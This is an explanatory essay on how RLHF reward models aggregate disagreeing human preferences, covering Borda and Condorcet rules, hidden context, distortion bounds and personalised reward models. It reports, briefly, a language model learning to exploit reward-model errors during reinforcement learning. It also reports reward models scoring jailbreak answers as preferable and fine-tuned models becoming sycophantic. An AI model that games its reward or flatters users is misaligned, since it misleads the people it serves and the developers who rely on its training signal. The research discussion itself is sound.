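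Each completion has three wins, so the Bradley-Terry model gives them all the same score and predicts an even split on pairs that split 67–33. The reward used in reinforcement learning then favours none of the three. Whichever completion a user receives, there is another that two of the three labellers would have preferred. Using majority labels doesn't break the tie, because they form the same cycle.

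When majority preferences form a cycle, the winner can depend entirely on the voting rule. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an example of 23 voters.

| Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 |
| A, C, B | 4 |
| B, C, A | 9 |
| C, A, B | 4 |
| C, B, A | 2 |

- **Borda count** chooses C, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Pooled Bradley-Terry training would do the same.
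- **Instant runoff** drops the option with the fewest first places, which is C. A then beats B by 12 to 11.
- **Ranked pairs** breaks the cycle by ignoring its narrowest majority, the 12–11 vote for A over B. This leaves B first.

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose such a rule deliberately, drawing on social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions from individual preferences. The field's best-known result, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. Arrow required the group ranking to respect unanimous preferences and to order any two options based only on how people rank those two. He proved that the only rules meeting both requirements are dictatorships, in which one person's ranking always decides.

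The basil scores fail Arrow's second condition, since removing C changes the order of A and B. Every acceptable alternative to the Bradley-Terry model must also fail it for some set of rankings. But some rules always pick the Condorcet winner when there is one. Under such a rule, removing a losing option such as C can't change the winner, because A still beats every option that remains.

### The case for putting B first

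B could reasonably be placed first in the basil example. Two of the five labellers rank A last, but none ranks B last. The three who prefer A put B directly behind it, while the two who prefer B put A two places lower. If each place in the ranking represents the same loss of satisfaction, the group loses three places in total with B and four with A.

Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers. A compromise that no group strongly objects to tends to score higher than an answer that divides people. This seems a sensible aim for a language model that has to serve everyone. The usual criticism is that the Borda count also favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

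The case for B depends on what its 5–0 win over C shows. A supporter of the Borda count can argue that where people rank C indicates how far apart they place A and B. A critic can reply that C is in the comparison only by chance. If the language model had produced a slightly shorter version of A instead of C, the same five people might have given A more wins than B.

Majority labels avoid this problem but discard the size of each majority. Fitting a reward model to them gives the Copeland rule from voting theory, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers take majority labels before fitting. Doing so changes the voting rule, even when the developer's aim is to clean the data.

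### When a minority cares more

Neither the Borda count nor the Copeland rule measures how much people care. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to US colleges. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often, which makes little difference to them but could badly harm the students who need it.

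For example, mentioning the grant might lower the benefit by one point for each of the 80% of students who don't need it and raise it by fifty points for each of the other 20%. The average gain would be 9.2 points per student, yet 80% of comparisons would favour leaving the grant out.

A student's income here is what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, which is anything that affects a labeller's choice but is not part of the reward model's input. Other examples are the labeller's identity, a passing mood, and a private reading of the instructions. The same researchers proved that Bradley-Terry training orders completions by Borda count whatever the hidden context is. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and scores that can take any value, with a small penalty to keep them finite.

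They also showed that this order matches the order of average benefit if people's deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every completion, so that no completion is more divisive than the others. Some unusual distributions are exceptions.

Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated judgements of items numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone values an item below 0.8 at its number. An item numbered 0.8 or above is worth twice its number in half of judgements and nothing in the other half. Item 0.9 is therefore worth 0.9 on average, but its Borda count is only 0.5, the same as that of item 0.4. The scores from ordinary training closely followed the Borda count.

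A different loss would not fully solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, without access to the hidden context, no deterministic method can always use such comparisons to rank completions correctly by average benefit, even with unlimited data. In their model, each comparison shows which completion someone prefers but not by how much. Developers might not always want to use the average, since it can give a small group with extreme preferences a lot of influence.

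Hidden context can also come from the instructions given to labellers. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public Anthropic dataset in which labellers judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then tested all three on jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer.

| Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
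|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled reward model kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness but gave the higher score to a quarter of the harmful answers. A labeller applying the harmlessness standard would presumably have rejected nearly all of them. The reward model could not distinguish which standard applied to a comparison, so its scores were a compromise between the two standards.

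### How much average benefit pooling can lose

In practice, choices do carry some information about strength of preference, because people tend to be more consistent when they care more. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how much this helps. They assume that each user values every completion somewhere between 0 and 1, and chooses between two completions by a personal Bradley-Terry model:

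$$P(\text{user prefers } x \text{ to } y) \;=\; \sigma\big(s\,(u_x-u_y)\big)$$

Here $u_x$ is the user's value for $x$, and $s$ sets how consistent users are. At $s=5$, a user who values one completion at 1 and the other at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

A method's distortion is the highest average value that any language model could achieve, divided by the average value that the method achieves, in the worst possible case. A distortion of 1 is perfect. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

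$$D \;=\; \frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

when there are many completions to choose from. At $s=5$, $D$ is about 2.5.

A small example shows where the loss comes from. Suppose 10% of users value completion X at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 90% value X at 0 and everything else at 0.044. At $s=5$, every completion, including X, wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. No method can pick out X from these data, although its average value is 0.10 and that of the others is 0.04. Each minority user's preference is over twenty times as strong as each majority user's, but a person can't choose X more than 100% of the time, so the comparisons understate the difference.

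Gölz and colleagues compared RLHF with this limit. If the language model may move any distance from its starting point, RLHF always picks the Borda winner. Its distortion is then at most $D^2$, or 6.4 at $s=5$. For large $s$, its worst-case distortion is at least about $s$, which is twice the limit. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves $D$ exactly. It uses no reward model and instead looks for a mix of completions that no other allowed mix would beat in head-to-head votes.

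The gap is far larger if the language model must stay close to its starting point, as it does in practice. RLHF's worst-case distortion then grows exponentially with $s$, while Nash learning's stays at $D$. In the proof, most comparisons involve a completion that the starting model almost never produces. The other completions' scores depend mainly on how they compare with that one, and RLHF chooses between them using these scores.

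These results assume unlimited comparisons and treat each prompt separately. They are worst cases, so they don't measure how much RLHF usually loses. Sampling the compared completions from the starting model itself would rule out the mismatch used in the proof, and Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the exponential loss can still occur in that case. They found that the distortion can be unlimited, even for a fixed $s$, if developers choose pairs in a correlated way. They raise this as a concern for Chatbot Arena, which shows new and highly ranked models more often.

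### Preferences that everyone shares

A pooled score should at least respect unanimous preferences, and it does when every completion can have its own score. If everyone prefers B to C, then B beats any third completion at least as often as C does, so B has more wins in total. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) showed that a pooled score can violate unanimous preferences when it has to be a weighted sum of fixed features, as it would be if training changed only the last layer of a reward model.

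A simplified version of their construction has two features, detail and clarity. For 70% of labellers, a completion's value is its detail plus its clarity. The other 30% dislike detail and don't care about clarity. The reward model is trained on everyone's rankings of completions P, Q and R, then scores a new completion, S.

| Completion | Detail | Clarity | Value to the 70% | Value to the 30% | Reward model's score |
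|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 1.15 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.58 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S (new) | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.58 |

The majority of labellers rank the first three completions P, Q, R from best to worst, and the minority rank them R, Q, P. The Bradley-Terry fit gives the three completions equally spaced scores. Differences in detail alone explain this spacing, so the reward model gives clarity no weight. All labellers would prefer S to R, but the reward model scores S below R because S has less detail.

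In Ge and colleagues' proof, the failure happens even on a pair in the training data. They add a near-copy of R that everyone prefers to R, and R still gets the higher score. The two completions are so alike that their comparison barely affects the weights and misordering them does little harm. The failure in the table seems more worrying in practice, because S is clearly different from R and a reward model constantly has to score completions it has never seen.

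Their theorem covers the Bradley-Terry loss and many other convex losses, even when every labeller ranks every completion. It also shows that these losses fail a second condition, pairwise majority consistency, which requires the scores to follow a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair if the features can express it. The basil scores fail this condition even with no restriction on features, since the ranking A, B, C agrees with the majority on all three pairs.

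Training on majority labels guarantees the second condition. But Ge and colleagues proved that, with fixed features, no rule that uses only the direction of each majority can always respect unanimous preferences, because such a rule treats a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote. They propose a rule that satisfies both conditions. It allows only rankings that the features can express and that respect every unanimous preference. Of the completions that these rankings allow in first place, it picks the one with the most head-to-head victories, then fills second place the same way, and so on.

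*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) points out that Bradley-Terry training on complete comparisons can't violate a unanimous preference among three completions whose features don't lie on a straight line, because a weighted sum can then produce any gaps between their scores. P, Q and R are such a set, so the failure appears only when S is included. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers another solution, a method based on linear programming that meets both conditions and also ranks a Condorcet winner first. It breaks any majority cycles by deleting some of the majority preferences, but never a unanimous one.

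These results are theoretical. Ge and colleagues say they did not aim to outperform existing RLHF methods, and their rule requires the majority's preference on every pair, which ordinary preference data don't contain. Large reward models have thousands of features and usually adjust them during training, so it is unclear how often their rankings go against a preference that everyone shares.

### How much the labeller pool matters

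Which answer comes first depends on both the voting rule and which labellers are hired. Suppose a share $p$ of labellers ranks the basil answers A, B, C and the rest rank them B, C, A. A wins an average of $2p$ comparisons per labeller and B wins $2-p$, so A comes first in the pooled scores only if $p$ is above two thirds. With majority labels, A comes first if $p$ is above half. A developer who pools all the labels would therefore teach the language model to prefer B if 60% of the labellers like long answers, and A if 70% do.

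Jha's *Whose Gold?*, an August 2026 preprint by an independent researcher, measured how far two real pools differ. On 2,885 of MultiPref's pairs (28%), the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The crowdworkers' answer differed from the experts' on 23.6% of these pairs, and the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2%. In MT-Bench, the benchmark's creators and outside experts chose opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparable items.

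These figures don't establish that experts and crowdworkers have different preferences. Suppose all four labellers came from one population that split 80–20 on every pair, with no ties. Any two of them would agree on 68% of pairs. When the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, the groups would still choose opposite winners 11% of the time by chance. Regrouping the labels so that each group had one expert and one crowdworker would show how much of the 9.2% comes from the difference between experts and crowdworkers, but Jha reports no such test.

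The win rates of the six models in MultiPref are better evidence of a difference between expert and crowd labels. Switching from expert to crowd labels changed the win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. A rough calculation from the number of comparisons suggests that chance alone would produce about 1 point, so some of the change is probably real.

Even so, both pools ranked the six models in the same order. Reversals in opposite directions largely cancel out when averaged over thousands of pairs, and most of the models were too far apart for the remaining shift to change their order. Two neighbouring models swap places only if their shifts differ by more than the gap between them, and Jha puts the standard deviation of that difference at 2.6 points. The closest pair was 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping.

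A longer leaderboard has more gaps between neighbours, and smaller ones. If ten models are spread evenly over the same range of win rates, each neighbouring pair is 2.2 points apart and has about a 20% chance of swapping. The chance that none of the nine pairs swaps is roughly $0.8^9$, or 13%. Jha estimates that the probability that at least one model changes place is 0.86 for ten models and 0.9997 for twenty.

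The exact probabilities may be unreliable. Jha checks the method on six models, where it estimates a 28% chance that their order changes. This matches the share of random resamples of the real data in which the order changed. But the estimate assumes the models are evenly spaced. With the real gaps, the same formula gives about 60%, so the match looks like a coincidence. Still, two models half a point apart can easily swap places when the labels change.

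Stable rankings also offer little reassurance to a developer training a reward model, because the model learns from individual labels. An older comparison found similar figures for individual labels. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) asked trained in-house labellers and labellers hired from the general public to judge the same 209 pairs. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%, or about nine pairs. The paper reports 77% and 6.5% when ties are excluded.

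Both papers also examined whether AI labellers agree more with experts than with other labellers, and their results differ. The three language models that Jha tested on MultiPref agreed with the crowd's majority 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the experts' majority. Yan and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts matched their in-house labellers on 64% of 85 pairs and the public on only 44%. They had selected mostly pairs on which the two groups disagreed, so these rates would not apply to ordinary data.

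### Demographics and public input

Labeller pools differ in more than expertise. *Hidden Consensus* cites a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups) and 48% favoured equal treatment regardless of race and religion. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia favoured equal treatment. If labellers judged two completions on this topic according to those views, the majority label would depend on where the developer recruited them.

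There is some evidence that such choices affect trained models. *Hidden Consensus* cites Ali and colleagues' *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values* (2026) as showing that labellers' demographic mix can change a model's behaviour. The same work found that the rating scale, the treatment of disagreement and the optimisation method can also affect it, so recruiting more varied labellers is not enough if a later step removes that variety.

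One response is to ask the public to rank completions, as OpenAI did in its 2025 collective alignment work. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing participants by the methods used for citizens' assemblies, which aim to represent a whole population, or letting the people affected by a system elect representatives.

A representative sample still needs a voting rule, and participants who care about the outcome may try to exploit it. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count can reward people for misreporting their preferences. In the basil example, the three people who prefer A could put it first if two of them falsely ranked the question above B, the short answer. B's total would fall from 7 wins to 5, and A would lead with 6. To plan this, they would need some idea of how everyone else would rank the answers. A contractor who judges unrelated pairs is unlikely to know this,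 but an organised group in a public exercise might.

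## Reward models that represent disagreement

A reward model that gives each completion a single score can show that people slightly prefer one answer on average, but not whether they broadly agree or split into opposed camps. Researchers have instead tried predicting a distribution of scores for each completion, keeping a separate score for each labeller or group, and inferring a user's scores from a few of their earlier choices.

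### A distribution of scores for each completion

Zhang and colleagues built a reward model that takes the usual prompt and completion as input, but outputs both the average and the variance of the scores people would give the completion. It learns from each labelled pair in four steps.

1. The reward model predicts a mean and a variance for both completions.
2. From these it calculates a normal (bell-shaped) distribution for the difference between the two scores. During training, the calculation allows for people judging similar completions alike.
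3. Fixed cut-offs turn this distribution into predicted labels. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant preference.
4. The loss measures how far the predicted share of each label is from the share of labellers who gave it.

For example, completion A might lead completion B by 0.5 on average in each of two pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in one pair and 2 in the other.

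| Predicted label | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 2% | 31% |
| A slightly better | 48% | 19% |
| Tie | 48% | 19% |
| B slightly better | 2% | 15% |
| B significantly better | 0% | 16% |

Almost nobody prefers B in the first pair, while nearly a third of people do in the second.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a version that predicts what share of labellers would give a completion each score from 1 to 5. This version needs labellers to score completions separately, as they did for HelpSteer2. The model treats a completion as divisive if it predicts many scores of 1 and many of 5.

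### Detecting contested pairs

An ordinary reward model could still signal disagreement by giving similar scores to two completions when labellers' preferences between them diverge. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 500 held-out pairs from each of MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using reward models built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta.

One of these models learned to predict HelpSteer2's combined 1-to-5 scores. Its average gap was 1.57 on pairs where no labeller rejected the majority's choice, 1.22 on contested pairs, and 1.34 on pairs where labellers significantly preferred opposite completions. The gap fell to 0.86 on pairs that most labellers called a tie, so its scores identified ties better than disagreement.

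Training on every label instead of the majority label made the models less confident in general. On MultiPref's agreed pairs, the Bradley-Terry model's average probability for the completion it favoured fell from 79% to 67%. Even so, Zhang and colleagues report that contested pairs got reward gaps similar to those of agreed pairs. Training on all labels gives the right gap for a pair if the model can fit that pair freely. But on a new pair, the model has to predict from the text alone whether people will disagree, and about ten thousand training pairs may be too few to learn that.

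The researchers compared detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. In this test, a pair counted as contested only if it had significant preferences in both directions. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen contested pair as more likely to divide people than a randomly chosen other pair. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. For ordinary reward models, the researchers treated a smaller gap between the two completions' rewards as a sign of disagreement.

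| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, earlier method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, new method | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicted shares of scores 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

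The best distributional model beat the standard ones by about 0.16 on each dataset, with little or no loss of accuracy. The earlier method, from Siththaranjan and colleagues' work on hidden context, did worse on both measures. It ignores ties and the strength of preferences, and assumes that people's scores for the two completions are unrelated.

The improvement is probably real, but the detector is weak. About 11% of MultiPref's pairs are contested in this strong sense, so the test set probably contained around 55 of them, which gives each AUROC a margin of error of roughly 0.08. If a developer used the 0.615 model to flag the 10% of pairs that looked most contested, about one flagged pair in five would actually be contested, assuming the model's ratings follow normal distributions. Flagging at random would give about one in nine. The model could therefore help a developer decide where to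 buy more labels, but it isn't reliable enough for decisions about individual prompts.

### Why pair labels don't fix the mean and variance

Fang and colleagues point out a problem with learning two numbers per completion from choices alone. If completion A has mean $\mu_A$ and standard deviation $s_A$, and B has $\mu_B$ and $s_B$, the normal model gives

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) \;=\; \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

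where $\Phi$ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. As with Bradley-Terry scores, only differences between the means matter. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation also leaves the probabilities unchanged. A 60% preference for A could reflect a lead of 0.25 with a combined standard deviation of 1, or a lead of 2.5 with a combined standard deviation of 10. Zhang and colleagues' cut-offs for ties and slight preferences do fix the scale, because doubling everything would change the predicted share of ties. They leave the overall level free, and they need graded labels.

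Fang and colleagues add two yes-or-no labels, called anchors, to individual completions. One records whether the completion's quality is above a low bar, $\tau_1$, and the other whether it is above a high bar, $\tau_2$. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the numbers of standard deviations that correspond to the probabilities of passing each bar. Then

$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2} \qquad\qquad \mu=\tau_1+s\,z_1$$

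Suppose the bars are at 0 and 2. The short basil answer passes the low bar in 84% of judgements and the high bar in 16%, so $z_1=1$ and $z_2=-1$, which gives a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The long answer passes the low bar in 69% of judgements and the high bar in 31%, so its mean is also 1 but its standard deviation is 2. A direct vote between the two would split evenly, so it would not show that the long answer divides people more.

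The training loss is the sum of two terms. One compares the predicted preference for each pair with its soft label. The other compares the anchor labels with the predicted chances that a completion falls below both bars, between them, or above both.

Existing datasets rarely contain such labels, so Fang and colleagues got them from either Skywork, an existing reward model, or DeepSeek-V4 acting as a judge. This weakens the link to human disagreement, because the formulas need the share of people who would place a completion above each bar, but one model gives only a single yes or no. The learned variance may therefore partly reflect how hard that model's answer is to predict.

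On RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, the anchored models scored between 78.4% and 82.1% when built on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and trained on MultiPref. A mean-and-variance model without anchors scored 73.2%, and Bradley-Terry on majority labels scored 75.9%. But on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, two of the anchored models scored 56.3% and 58.2%, below the 59.3% of an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels. After training on HelpSteer3, the anchored models beat all the others on both benchmarks.

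Fang and colleagues also used the reward models to train a small language model and to pick the best of several completions, and had another reward model grade the results. The anchored models did best at picking completions and remained stable in reinforcement learning. With the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels and the mean-and-variance model without anchors, results soon got worse because the language model learned to exploit the reward models' errors. Picking completions by a pessimistic score, such as the level that 90% of judgements would exceed, worked better than picking by a more optimistic one. In the basil example, this rule would choose the short answer (−0.28) over the long one (−1.56).

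These gains don't show that the anchored models represent disagreement. The other reward models in the main comparison had no labels from Skywork or DeepSeek, so the gains may simply come from the judgement of these stronger models. Training a Bradley-Terry model with the same extra labels would test this. The main results also don't compare the predicted variance with how much people disagreed.

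### A score for each labeller or group

A distribution shows that some people dislike a completion, but not who they are. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that also takes the labeller's identity as input.

1. An existing reward model turns the prompt and completion into a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. The new model uses this list to calculate a few basic scores (eight in its standard setting), which are the same for everyone. Training determines what they measure.
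3. Each labeller has a weight for every basic score, made up of a shared part and a personal part. The weighted sum is that labeller's score for the completion.
4. The loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss on each labeller's own choices, with a penalty that discourages large weights.

If $b_k$ is the $k$th basic score, $\bar w_k$ its shared weight and $\delta_{u,k}$ labeller $u$'s personal adjustment, then

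$$r_u(x,y)=\sum_k(\bar w_k+\delta_{u,k})\,b_k(x,y)$$

Suppose one basic score measures detail, and the long basil answer scores one point higher than the short one. If Ann's total weight on that score is 1, there is a 73% chance that she prefers the long answer. If Ben's is −1, the chance that he prefers it is 27%. When both personal adjustments are zero, the model gives each answer a single score for everyone.

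An earlier method, LoRe, does not allow negative weights, so it needs two basic scores to represent Ann and Ben. When Eldagla and colleagues simulated labellers with opposed tastes and gave each method only one basic score, LoRe predicted 51% of choices correctly and their method predicted 89%.

When each labeller has made too few choices to support an individual score, a developer can score completions for groups of labellers instead. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, find these groups using only each labeller's choices. The developer sets the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm assigns each labeller to the group whose reward model best predicts their choices overall, then trains each reward model on its members' choices with the Bradley-Terry loss. It repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. Each completion then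 gets one score per group.

They tested this on 60 labellers simulated by GPT-4, each instructed to favour one of two styles. After four rounds, every labeller was in the right group. The test was easy because the labellers were designed to form two distinct groups.

The same simulations showed that a single reward model can fit a minority badly. When the two groups were the same size, the model predicted 66.8% of one group's choices and 70.4% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, it predicted 71.6% of the first group's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

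### A score inferred from earlier choices

Neither method has a ready-made score for someone who wasn't in the training data. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model trained to adapt to such people. The model takes a few of the user's past comparisons, along with the new prompt and completion, and outputs that user's score for the completion. Like the per-labeller model, it combines shared basic scores using personal weights.

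During training, the researchers split each person's comparisons into two sets. The model starts from weights common to everyone and takes a few training steps on the first set to reduce the Bradley-Terry loss. It then predicts the person's choices in the second set. The researchers use its errors to adjust the starting weights and the basic scores, so that the same few steps will work better for the next person. They count people whose choices are hard to predict more heavily, so that the model doesn't serve only typical users.

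Suppose the starting weight on detail is 0.2, which gives the long basil answer a 55% chance of being preferred. A new user then picks a short answer over one that scores one point higher on detail. With a step size of 1, that choice lowers the weight to −0.35 and the chance to 41%. A second such choice lowers them to −0.76 and 32%.

### What to do with a contested prompt

A developer who could predict perfectly who prefers what would still have to decide which completion the language model should produce. Suppose a reward model has correctly learned how two groups of users value the long and short basil answers. These values out of 10 are invented.

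| | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Users who like detail (60%) | 10 | 4 |
| Users who like brevity (40%) | 1 | 8 |
| Average | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Worst-off group | 1 | 4 |

Maximising the average means giving everyone the long answer, which leaves users who like brevity with almost nothing. The average over many prompts could still be fair to everyone if different people lose each time, because those who lose on one prompt may gain on another. But users who like brevity would lose whenever length is the issue.

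Chakraborty and colleagues instead maximise the score of the worst-off group. At each step of reinforcement learning, their method finds the group with the lowest score under the current language model and trains the model to raise it. If the model must always give the same answer, this rule picks the short one. The model can also vary its answers, and giving the long one 31% of the time would bring both groups' average scores to about 5.8.

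In Chakraborty and colleagues' tests with two simulated groups, this approach won 57.5% and 60.0% of comparisons with the starting model. GPT-4 judged the comparisons separately for each group. Ordinary RLHF won 56.0% and 52.0% with equal groups, and 55.1% and 45.1% with a ten-to-one majority. The comparison with equal groups is fairer because the researchers learned their group scores from evenly divided labellers. They used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

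The main difficulty in protecting the worst-off group is identifying it. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so one group's scores could all be higher than another's without that group being better off. A developer could instead measure each group's improvement over the starting model, but a one-point improvement may still not mean the same to both groups. A very small group with extreme tastes could also determine what everyone gets, unless the developer sets a minimum group size. *MPO* (2025), a paper on combining models with different preferences, also objects that balancing several reward models makes training unstable and expensive.

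Asking users which kind of answer they want avoids having to choose between groups. If everyone then gets the answer they prefer, the average is 9.2, and if annoyance at the question lowers each person's score by 2 points, the average is still 7.2. The objection is that people find unnecessary questions annoying, and all five labellers in the original basil example preferred the short answer to a question. AI judges also give questions lower scores. On ambiguous prompts, Zhang and colleagues found that a judge gave an average of 6.94 out of 10 to completions that asked for clarification and 8.48 to those that covered several interpretations. They argue that both are reasonable policies and that developers should remove divisive prompts from benchmarks that use AI judges.

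One answer to the objection is to ask only when people are likely to disagree, though current detectors are poor at predicting that. Another is to ask once about a lasting preference, such as length, and remember the reply. Some evidence suggests that people would accept this. In a survey for *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people were more favourable to systems that ask about their preferences than to those that infer them from chat history or demographics.

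Adapting without asking could reach an average of 9.2 without trying users' patience, but only if the system recognises each user's taste. If it is right with probability $p$ for both kinds of user, the average is $2.8+6.4p$. That beats giving everyone the long answer when $p$ is above 56%, and beats asking when $p$ is above 69%. If a user's choices about length reflect their taste 70% of the time, one earlier choice would be just enough to beat asking, and the majority of five would be right 84% of the time. But most earlier choices won't be about length, so a few past comparisons may not help much in predicting which length a user prefers.

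A more serious worry is that a model that adapts to people may tell them what they want to hear. Kirk and colleagues found that fine-tuned models became more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. The model they trained on everyone's pooled preferences changed in the same way, so the problem isn't specific to personalisation. A developer could also limit adaptation to harmless matters such as length and format. The model would then shorten its answers for Ben, but it wouldn't advise him on how to hit his dog just because he had approved of such answers before.

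### The data these models need

A distributional model needs several people's labels on the same pair, at least for testing its predictions. A per-labeller or group model needs a record of who gave each label. Inferring preferences from earlier choices requires enough labels from each person to both adapt the model and check the result.

| Dataset | Labellers | Labels on the same item | Labels per person | Records who gave each label |
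|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 people in 75 countries | One | Median of 6 conversations | Yes |
| MultiPref | 227 | Four per pair | About 184 on average | Yes |
| HelpSteer2, individual labels | About 1,000 | Three to five per pair | Unknown | No |
| Community Alignment | About 15,000 people in five countries | Ten or more people on 2,582 prompts | Median of 26 conversations | Yes |

Zhang and colleagues have since released HelpSteer2's individual labels, so the dataset can be used for distributional models, but not for per-labeller models, because the labels don't identify who gave them.

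PRISM, by contrast, identifies its participants, but as Jha notes, only one person took part in each conversation. Training a model to learn how their tastes differ therefore requires assuming that patterns in those tastes hold across prompts.

Some people in Community Alignment see the same prompts. According to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), its users usually choose the topic, but about 2% of the time they see a ready-made first prompt. They pick the best of four completions, whereas PRISM's participants scored each completion from 1 to 100. Picking one completion gives only three pairs, the chosen completion against each of the others, and doesn't show how strong the preference was.

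*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, also addresses a problem that more labels can't solve. Completions sampled from a language model in the ordinary way tend to resemble one another, and labellers can't show a preference for something that none of the options offers. Community Alignment therefore uses sets of completions sampled to differ from each other. Two thirds of its comparisons are in languages other than English.

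### Tests on real labellers

Many tests of personalised reward models use simulated people with clear, opposed tastes. Results with real people have been much weaker.

Kirk and colleagues invited PRISM's participants back after two years, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. One was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without further training, and another was a Llama model with a description of the user in its prompt. The researchers fine-tuned the third on all of PRISM's preferences. They trained the fourth on the same data but also learned ten vectors for each participant, which the system placed in front of that person's prompts.

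Participants preferred both fine-tuned models to the other two, but the personalised one was only marginally better than the one trained on pooled preferences. Kirk and colleagues point out that a model trained on pooled data can adapt to users indirectly, because people with different preferences tend to ask different things. Some participants' tastes may also have changed in two years. Everyone in the experiment had supplied training data, so it doesn't test new users, for whom the fourth model uses one generic set of vectors.

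Eldagla and colleagues tested their reward model on new users, 200 English-speaking participants from Community Alignment with a median of 225 comparisons each. It predicted choices about 3 percentage points more accurately than the existing reward model it was built on, which scored 64.0%. The entire gain came from the shared weights. Setting everyone's personal adjustments to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, and the adjustments didn't help even for the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons. The results on PRISM were similar.

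To test the model on new users, they trained the shared part on 140 people and fitted personal adjustments for the other 60 from 5, 10, 25 or 50 comparisons. The adjustments never improved on the shared score, and those fitted from five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. The shared score alone still predicted the new people's choices 2.9 points better than the original reward model did.

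To check that their method could find personal tastes, the researchers added an artificial one to PRISM's data, with half the users favouring a quality and half disliking it. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the method can detect strong, opposed tastes from the amount of data in PRISM, but it could still miss weaker ones. They also kept the original reward model's text representation fixed, and it may have dropped details that matter only to some people because that model was trained on pooled preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues raise the further possibility that some labellers have no stable preferences to learn.

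Some earlier success came from a data error. When Eldagla and colleagues examined LoRe's public code, they found that it stored each chosen completion as plain text and each rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a reward model could identify the rejected completion by its punctuation. Fixing the error lowered LoRe's accuracy from about 98% to 59%, no better than the reward model it started from. LoRe's developers confirmed in correspondence that the error had affected their published results. Cai and colleagues report that their method consistently beat earlier ones on personal preference data, but given this history, an independent replication would be valuable.

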